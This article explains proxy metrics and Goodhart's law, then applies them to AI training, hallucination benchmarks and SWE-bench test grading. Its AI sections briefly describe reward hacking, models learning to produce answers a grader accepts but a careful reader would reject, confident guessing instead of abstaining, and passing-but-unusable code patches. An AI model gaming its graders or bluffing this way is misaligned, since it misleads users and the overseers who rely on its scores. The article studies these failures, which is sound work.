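# Proxy metrics: how accuracy, engagement, efficiency and compliance can be maximised while the goal behind them is lost

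## Why designers use proxies and how proxies come apart from goals

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more than students who stay silent. To increase learning, she announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students now have a reason to ask questions even when they are not curious. Some of those questions will waste the class's time, so students may well learn less even though they ask more questions.

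The goal in this example is learning. A goal is what the designer, or the people affected, want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the number of questions, a measurable quantity that the teacher uses in place of the goal to judge her students. Divergence means that the proxy improves while the goal stays the same or gets worse. How likely this is depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a person, organisation or training process pushes to raise the proxy. A teacher who keeps a private tally of questions applies almost no pressure, and her tally probably remains a fair sign of who is learning. If the tally decides the whole grade, the pressure is heavy and the tally soon becomes a poor sign of learning. Goodhart's law is the usual name for the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once someone makes it a target.

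### Why goals resist specification

Designers use proxies because, for most complex goals, nobody can both define the goal exactly and observe it. A teacher who could do both for learning would not need a proxy.

Goals are hard to specify partly because people often recognise what they want when they see it but cannot state it as a rule. An editor can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one within a minute, but if she turns that judgement into a checklist (short sentences, defined terms, plenty of examples), some muddled explanations will pass and some clear ones will fail. What counts as good also varies with context. Two lines are enough for an answer about a train time but too short for one about a cancer diagnosis, so no fixed rule about length will suit everyone.

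People also disagree about goals. Manheim points out that a committee whose members hold different values may have no coherent goal, in which case no metric can track what "the committee" wants. In his main example, education, schools might aim at a satisfying life, readiness for the job market, intellectual curiosity or an informed citizenry, and these aims can conflict. The results also appear late, often decades after the pupil has left, when they can no longer guide decisions about that pupil or teacher. Schools rely instead on grades and completion rates, which Manheim describes as poorly correlated with the long-term outcomes.

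Other goals cannot be observed directly in ordinary times. A bank regulator wants banks that would survive a crisis, but in a calm year it cannot see which ones would. It can instead require each bank to hold a certain percentage of capital reserves. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, accountants would then rearrange balance sheets until they legally showed the highest possible reserves, and the reserve figure would become a worse guide to the bank's stability.

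Metrics can still be useful. Manheim credits them with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education. According to *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an otherwise critical essay in The American Interest, publishing hospital infection rates or airlines' punctuality can expose real problems and spur people to fix them. The essay argues that these early successes add to the danger because they encourage managers to use metrics for less suitable activities. It predicts the most trouble in large organisations with specialised work, where the people measuring the work are separate from those doing it.

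Designers also use proxies because they are easier to measure than the goal. Counting the lines of code that a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs, and Manheim observes that organisations often settle for what is easy to count. He also gives an example from dietary research. People once treated total fat intake as bad for health, but later work found that the kind of fat matters a great deal. Trans fats do harm, while polyunsaturated fats seem to do good, so a person who cut total fat could have cut the beneficial kind. Over time, managers may also forget that the number is a substitute for the goal, a confusion that accounting researchers call surrogation. Nobody then checks whether the goal is still moving with the proxy.

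### Four common proxies

Accuracy, the share of answers that a grader marks right on a set of questions, is a proxy for correctness. It does not cover questions outside the set, and it usually does not reflect how an answer was reached, so a lucky guess counts as much as knowledge. It also counts all errors equally, though a wrong drug dose can do much more harm than a wrong film date.

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots often want their products to be valuable to users, but what they measure is engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. A person may return to a service every day because it helps, because it makes them anxious, or out of habit, and the log entry is the same in each case. Engagement data also leave out people who are affected by a post but never use the service.

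Efficiency is the amount of output per hour, per worker or per pound. Managers use it in place of effectiveness, which is how well the output achieves its purpose. One employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and they began holding quick interviews that did little to help people find suitable work. Output per hour had risen if each interview counted as output, but that measure left out whether the interviews were useful.

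Regulators and companies use compliance, which means meeting a written rule or passing a prescribed test, as a proxy for safety. But a rule can cover only the hazards its writers thought of, and a test shows how a product behaves only under the test's conditions. A product may therefore comply fully and still be dangerous in a way the rule omits or under conditions the test didn't include.

### Where the idea comes from

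Three lines of work in the 1970s, in economics, social science and management, led to much the same worry. The best known began at the Bank of England, which the monetary economist Charles Goodhart joined in 1968. The International Monetary Fund was urging Britain to set ceilings on credit growth, a policy that makes sense only if demand for money depends predictably on incomes and interest rates. The Bank asked Goodhart to test this. He recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relationship looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the result as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, which a new system replaced in 1971.

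Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes the next few years as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation for it stopped working within a couple of years of his estimating it. He argued that the policy had caused this by changing how banks behaved. Once free of the limits, banks competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Critics blamed monetary policy for being too loose.

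Goodhart was intrigued that, while similar equations were failing in most developed economies, the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred, kept working. He made this point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), any regular pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

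Later evidence gave the footnote some support. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) cites a comparison of developed economies which found that, in each country, the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. This is only suggestive, because central banks did not pick their targets at random. "Collapse" may also be too strong a word for the British case. The relationship Goodhart had estimated broke, but broad money still had some value as an indicator, since its surge and later slowdown came before those in inflation. Goodhart recalls that British monetarists concluded from this that broad money was the indicator that mattered most.

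In 1976 the American social scientist Donald Campbell, writing about government statistics, argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but one stronger example compares two indicators in the same city. Chicago had elaborate safeguards for its elections and very few for its census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until shortly before he wrote, nobody had used the census figures for political decisions.

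Campbell's clearest example of a distorted activity came from Texarkana, where a school programme paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but stopped being so when the scores became the aim.

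In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described a simpler error, which he called the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. A university hopes that its professors will teach well but promotes them for publishing. The reward goes to the wrong activity from the start, so the error doesn't depend on a statistical regularity breaking down. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that many organisations have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department, for example, may in practice do something close to social work, whatever its official purpose. They argued that an apparent mismatch between rewards and hopes can be a sensible way to achieve both goals. An observer who sees a proxy rise while a stated goal shows no progress may therefore be relying too heavily on the stated goal as a description of what the organisation is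 trying to achieve.

The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from a later paper, Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's study of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was condensing a remark by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her wording is more memorable than Goodhart's and much broader. Goodhart had described a tendency in relationships that governments try to exploit, while her sentence covers every measure and every target. Read literally, it is too strong, since a hospital that made its infection rate a target and then had fewer infections would be a counterexample.

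### Four mechanisms

A slogan of this kind also doesn't explain why the measure should fail. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Building on an earlier list by Garrabrant, they distinguish four mechanisms by what causes the collapse.

In the regressional case, the proxy diverges from the goal by chance. Any imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Choosing basketball players by height is an everyday example. Height helps, but *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy, notes that the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

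Extremal failures happen when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. One cause is a model that was always too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, which works within that stretch but is badly wrong beyond it. Another is a real change in how things behave. A wind gauge may read correctly up to the speed it was built for and too low above it, so anyone who predicts storm damage from its readings will be wrong in the worst storms.

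The causal mechanism requires somebody to intervene. For example, a teacher can raise the marks in the register without teaching pupils anything. In less blatant cases, the person acts on something connected to both the proxy and the goal. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If the teacher drills everyone in test-taking, scores may rise on both, but each score becomes a weaker predictor of the other. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even when a designer understands every relationship correctly, because the action itself changes the relationship. For instance, a developer may have a perfect map of wind speeds, but building enough windmills in one place will slow the wind there.

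Adversarial failures involve other people with aims of their own, as when a young player who wants a professional contract lies about his height. Sometimes these people already have a purpose and manipulate the measure to serve it. In other cases, the designer's incentive gives them the motive. In the standard story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as doubtful history, but this kind of failure is still called the "cobra effect".

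The mechanisms often occur together. In the classroom example at the beginning, curiosity had probably produced both the questions and the learning, so rewarding questions encouraged a symptom of curiosity without increasing curiosity itself. This is a causal failure. The grade also gave students a reason to ask questions for show, which is a cobra effect. It is useful to tell the mechanisms apart because they call for different responses. For example, more precise measurement reduces regressional error but does little against lying.

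### Choosing the best of a thousand

The regressional mechanism is the simplest to work through in numbers, and the results are less gloomy than the slogan suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, which could be job applicants, drug compounds or versions of a computer program. Each has a goal value, which nobody can see, and a score, which everybody can:

score = goal + error

Suppose the goal and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate chosen at random then has an expected goal value of 0.

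The calculation needs the expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For *n* = 1,000 this is about 3.24, so the best candidate in the pool has a goal value of 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out than the goal values because they also contain the error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest score is then about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6, on average. Since goal and error have the same spread, each contributes on average half of any given score, so the candidate with the highest score has an expected goal value of about 2.3.

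Someone who took the score at face value would expect 4.6 but get 2.3, half as much. That is still far better than the 0 from a random choice, and it is 71% of the 3.24 from choosing with a perfect measure. Changing the number of candidates gives the following averages.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's goal value | Overstatement | Best goal value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
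| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching more options applies more optimisation pressure, which raises both the goal value of the chosen option and the amount by which the proxy overstates it. Arbital, crediting Garrabrant, likewise notes that picking the highest proxy score is still the best strategy available when the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated. How much this strategy achieves depends on the quality of the proxy. If the proxy's error has three times the spread of the goal, the top option out of 1,000 scores about 10.3 on the proxy but has a goal value of only 1.0.

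Not everyone agrees that this is Goodhart's law. The commentary *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional case is not, and that the taxonomy leaves some other kinds of failure less prominent, many of which are easier to describe as conflicts between a principal and the agent who acts for it. The first objection has some merit, since in the example nobody changes their behaviour and the candidates stay the same. But the score does become less informative in the range where the selector uses it. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all candidates and about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. A selector who looked only at the finalists might well decide that the score had stopped working.

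The table's reassuring result depends on its assumptions, above all that every candidate's error has the same spread. Arbital gives an example in which the spreads differ. Five options are each worth $10, and the estimates of their worth are typically off by about $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by $100. None of the estimates is biased, yet the highest of the ten will belong to a losing option about nine times in ten, because the poorly understood options produce the largest errors. Selecting the highest estimate therefore favours the options the evaluator knows least about, and does worse than choosing at random. Mathematicians have since proved more general results about when further selection moves the outcome away from the goal.

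### How developers of AI systems optimise a score

The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The goal affects training only through the reward, so if a lucky guess and a well-founded answer receive the same reward, the algorithm strengthens the habits behind both.

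This is a much larger search than choosing among a thousand candidates, even though no one lists the options. Arbital argues that a procedure which improves a system in small steps towards a higher estimated value will follow errors in the estimate just as readily as real improvements. One result is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task.

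For a task such as giving helpful advice, no simple program can compute the reward, and people cannot read millions of attempts. Developers therefore collect human ratings of a smaller number of answers, often by asking which of two is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. These predictions are a proxy for the raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for what is good for the user, and each proxy may differ from what it stands for. The predictions are likely to be least accurate for answers unlike any that the raters saw, and hard training can push the model being trained towards such answers, which is another case of the extremal mechanism.

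Once a product has users, a company can optimise it by A/B testing. The company randomly assigns each user to the existing version or a changed one, then compares a recorded quantity between the two groups, such as the share of users who return the next day. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference is good evidence that the change caused it, but it shows only the effect on the recorded quantity. If a change makes people return more often but regret it, a company that records only returns will count the change as a success. A company that runs hundreds of such tests and keeps the winning versions is optimising for the recorded quantity, even if no manager has named it as a target.

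Developers and customers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The grader may be a program that checks each answer against a stored key or runs the code the model has written, or it may be a second model or a person who judges the answer. A developer who runs a benchmark once, after finishing a model, is hardly optimising for its score. If the developer tries fifty versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will tend to overstate the model's ability for the reason in the table above. If the developer also trains the model on similar tasks with the same kind of grader, the model can learn to give answers that the grader accepts but a careful reader would reject.

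## Accuracy: factual questions marked right or wrong

The simplest way to mark a factual question is to give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions marked this way. It knows 60 of the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40 (researchers call this abstention), it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 8 of them right and 32 wrong, so its accuracy rises to about 68%. Most users would be better off if it abstained, since almost a third of its answers are false when it guesses and nothing distinguishes them from the true ones. Deducting one point per error reverses the ranking, because abstaining still scores 60 but guessing scores only about 68 − 32 = 36.

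Right-or-wrong marking makes guessing worthwhile even when the chance of success is tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will look better than one that admits it doesn't know.

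That post summarises *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this incentive helps explain why chatbots still hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They say that early training produces false answers, and that the way models are scored afterwards discourages developers from removing these answers. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they added an experiment with four leading models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

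### How false answers arise

It would be natural to blame hallucinations on false statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce errors even if every statement in that text were true. Their proof compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them taken from the training text and half picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to each statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's rate of errors when it writes then has a lower limit:

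error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real text falls above the cut-off and how often the model's own output does. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

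The factor of two follows from how the model sorts statements by probability. If it mistakes an error for a valid statement, it must give that error a probability above the cut-off, which is at least twice the error's share of the pile. The model can also wrongly reject a true statement because its probability is low. If such statements are common in real text, a calibrated model must write low-probability statements about as often. There are too few true ones to make up that amount, so most of the rest must be false. A calibrated model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will therefore write errors at least about 20% of the time, and possibly much more often.

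Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn, but birthdays have no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The proof uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about one in five new birthday questions from the same source will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model will answer such questions about as often as the training text does, and it can only make up the dates.

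The exact bound is weaker than this rule of thumb because it subtracts correction terms. Assuming perfect calibration, the 20% becomes about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. The bound also doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Invented references have been a prominent problem, even though authors and websites repeat the titles of books and articles many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how neural networks store such facts.

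Hallucinations are still avoidable in a finished product. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to remove false answers, and several of their methods reduce them. The second part of the explanation covers why these methods have not reduced them further.

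### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards used in mid-2025, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, an invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

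These scores can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmark, because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. Adding a separate test for hallucinations may not help much if a more cautious model does worse on nine other tests. However, the survey was small, and because it covered only scoring rules, it is not evidence of how often a developer has rejected a more reliable model because of its accuracy score.

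Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini therefore scores higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so the incentive to maximise accuracy is not always decisive.

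### A method that reduced both errors and accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether judging models by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models released in 2025. The table gives the results before and after adding the consistency check. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two scores.

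| Model | Accuracy | Score with one point off per error | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 30% → 20% |

GPT-5's errors fell by about two-thirds, but it also withheld some correct answers, so its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. For all four models, a developer would reject the check if choosing by accuracy but adopt it if each error lost a point. Accuracy clearly diverges from the goal here, at least for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is worse than none. The result covers only one method, which Kalai and colleagues chose for its simplicity, and a better method might remove errors while losing fewer correct answers.

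### Stating the penalty in the question

Deducting points for errors is an old idea, and some national exams, including India's JEE, use it. The size of the deduction determines how confident a test-taker should be before answering. Suppose an error costs *L* points and an answer has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If *t* is that threshold, rearranging gives the penalty that produces it:

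*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. In the example at the start of this section, each guess had a 20% chance of being right, so guessing and abstaining would have been equally good with a penalty of a quarter of a point. With a penalty of 1 point, each guess lost 0.6 points on average, so the 40 guesses lost 24 points in total and reduced the score from 60 to 36.

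Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, which they call an open rubric. They want the main benchmarks to do this, not just separate hallucination tests. The same model can then come first at every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that is cautious enough for one penalty will be too cautious or too bold for another, and developers have no obvious way to agree on the right one. GPT-5-mini's caution had lowered its accuracy to 16.0%, but when the question told it to make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

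The researchers repeated the consistency experiment with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, and the check now improved the score of every model at every penalty. The improvement at 0 is less impressive because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The larger penalties also showed a limit of the proposal. Models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

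Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a test with stated penalties differs from ordinary use, where people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. The right penalty also depends on the context. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out other things a good adviser might do, such as giving a tentative answer or asking what the question means. A biography with one wrong date could be marked wrong, just like one with ten. A penalised score is therefore still a proxy, though probably a better one than accuracy when errors are harmful.

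### Whether better incentives are enough

One objection to changing the scoring is that hallucinations will disappear anyway as models become more accurate or search the web. OpenAI replies that some questions have no answer anyone can find. Right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

A harder objection to answer is that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but not the ability to tell which of its answers are wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They told it how confident it should be before answering, with thresholds of 65% and 85%, and scored abstentions as 0. Without further training, it answered 79% of trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Its average score was −0.14, lower than if it had always abstained, so stating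 the threshold did not make it cautious enough.

Terven and colleagues then tried four versions of reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors. Average scores ranged from −0.03 to +0.01, and the differences between versions were not consistent across training runs. A separate component that they trained to predict whether an answer was right did better, with an average score of +0.04. It let through 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. What it learned about when to abstain did not reliably carry over to a second set of questions, where it scored slightly below zero. The score was still slightly negative after a person checked some of the automatic marking, which had rejected a number of correct answers.

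Part of the difficulty may come from how reinforcement learning works. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. If the model answers every time, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally and leaves the comparison unchanged. The algorithm gets a signal about when to abstain only if the model already abstains some of the time.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes another way this training can fail. Two small models earned 1 point for a correct answer to a medical exam question, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". Qwen3-4B's errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. Its average training score still rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The other model, IBM's Granite, ended up abstaining on every question, which scores higher than answering everything if a model is often wrong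 and cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Granite originally got about 47% right, so answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 per question, whereas abstaining earned 0.3. The test had only around 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Granite's collapse is too large to be chance.

These results qualify the incentive explanation but do not refute it. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues compared training that penalised errors with training that rewarded only correct answers. Across three models and two sets of questions, the penalty improved scores in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Some advantage was to be expected because the final test also penalised errors. Still, the experiments suggest that right-or-wrong rewards encourage harmful guessing, and that removing them helps even if it does not fully train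 a model to identify its own limits.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark in November 2025 that penalises guessing. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

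At first, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), ranked Claude 4.1 Opus highest and reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Models also differed greatly in how often they guessed. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Public leaderboards alone cannot explain this difference, because the models' developers all faced the same ones.

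By September 2026 the top score on the original benchmark was 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. In October the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 published questions that developers could have used in training. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

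The leader's error rate also follows from those two figures. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the leader answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave only part of the answer on the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12/21, or 57%, of the questions it did not get right, though the published figures are rounded and the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Overall reliability has improved greatly since 2025, but when the best model lacks the right answer to one of these difficult questions, it still gives a wrong one more often than not.

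Whether 12 errors in 100 are acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. If each error lost 9 points, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and a user would be better off with no answers. A model told about the larger penalty might abstain more.

The 57% is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate: of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rather than abstaining. It is a useful measure of restraint but a poor measure of reliability, because it can get worse as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%. Something like this may have happened with real models. On the original benchmark, Claude 4.1 Opus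 had a rate of 48% when it led in November 2025. Claude Fable 5.1, which had a far higher net score by September 2026, had a rate of about 73%, judging from its accuracy of 67% and net score of 43.

The hallucination rate can also look excellent for a model that can answer very few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with about 1.7 billion weights, has the third-lowest rate on the December leaderboard, at 8%. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion weights. LFM3-1.7B probably declines most of the questions. Its low rate is still a real achievement, since an earlier small model from the same company had a net score of −83, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That score means the earlier model got at least 83% of the questions wrong. OpenAI points out that it may be easier for small models to recognise their limits. A model with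 no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are. But a model that mostly abstains is of little use to someone who needs answers, however low its hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its general Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, counts for 5%. For the model in the opening example, guessing would earn 6.8 of those 15 points and abstaining would earn 11, so this part of the index no longer rewards guessing. However, a model that never answered a question would still get 5 points. On Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* page, LFM3-1.7B scores 6 on the whole index, and by the published weights about 4.6 of those points would come from its low hallucination rate.

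## Accuracy: computer programs marked by automated tests

Computer code seems easier to mark than factual answers, because a grader can run it and see what happens. Programmers already write tests, which are small programs that run part of a larger one and check the result. AI developers borrowed the method to measure how well models write software. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024.

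Each task comes from a real bug report. In one, Django, a free toolkit for building websites, rejected usernames that contained forbidden characters but accepted a name that ended in an invisible line break. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, explores the files and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other group passed before and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. As with factual questions marked right or wrong, a failed attempt scores the same as giving up.

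The programmers who originally fixed each bug wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to mark other people's. Weak tests can let a wrong patch through, and overly strict tests can reject a right one. The bug reports and fixes are also public, so a model may have seen the answer in training, which is called contamination. Weak tests and contamination raise the pass rate while strict tests lower it, so readers cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether it is too high or too low.

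### What maintainers thought of the patches

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether patches that pass the tests are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. In its main analysis, METR assumed that they would reject any patch that failed the tests.

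A strict maintainer would reject many patches whoever wrote them, so METR also included 47 patches that people had written and the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and still about 24 points below after it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted their patches on a little under a quarter, or about a third after the adjustment.

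The maintainers rejected passing patches for several reasons. Some patches did not fix the bug, and others fixed it but broke other code, which means the tests were too weak. Other patches worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at their main task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly by writing cleaner code. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often a passing patch is wrong, but it is a reasonable estimate of how often one is not ready to use.

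METR does not conclude that the models could not have done better. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer objected, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The human baseline rests on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between about 55% and 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

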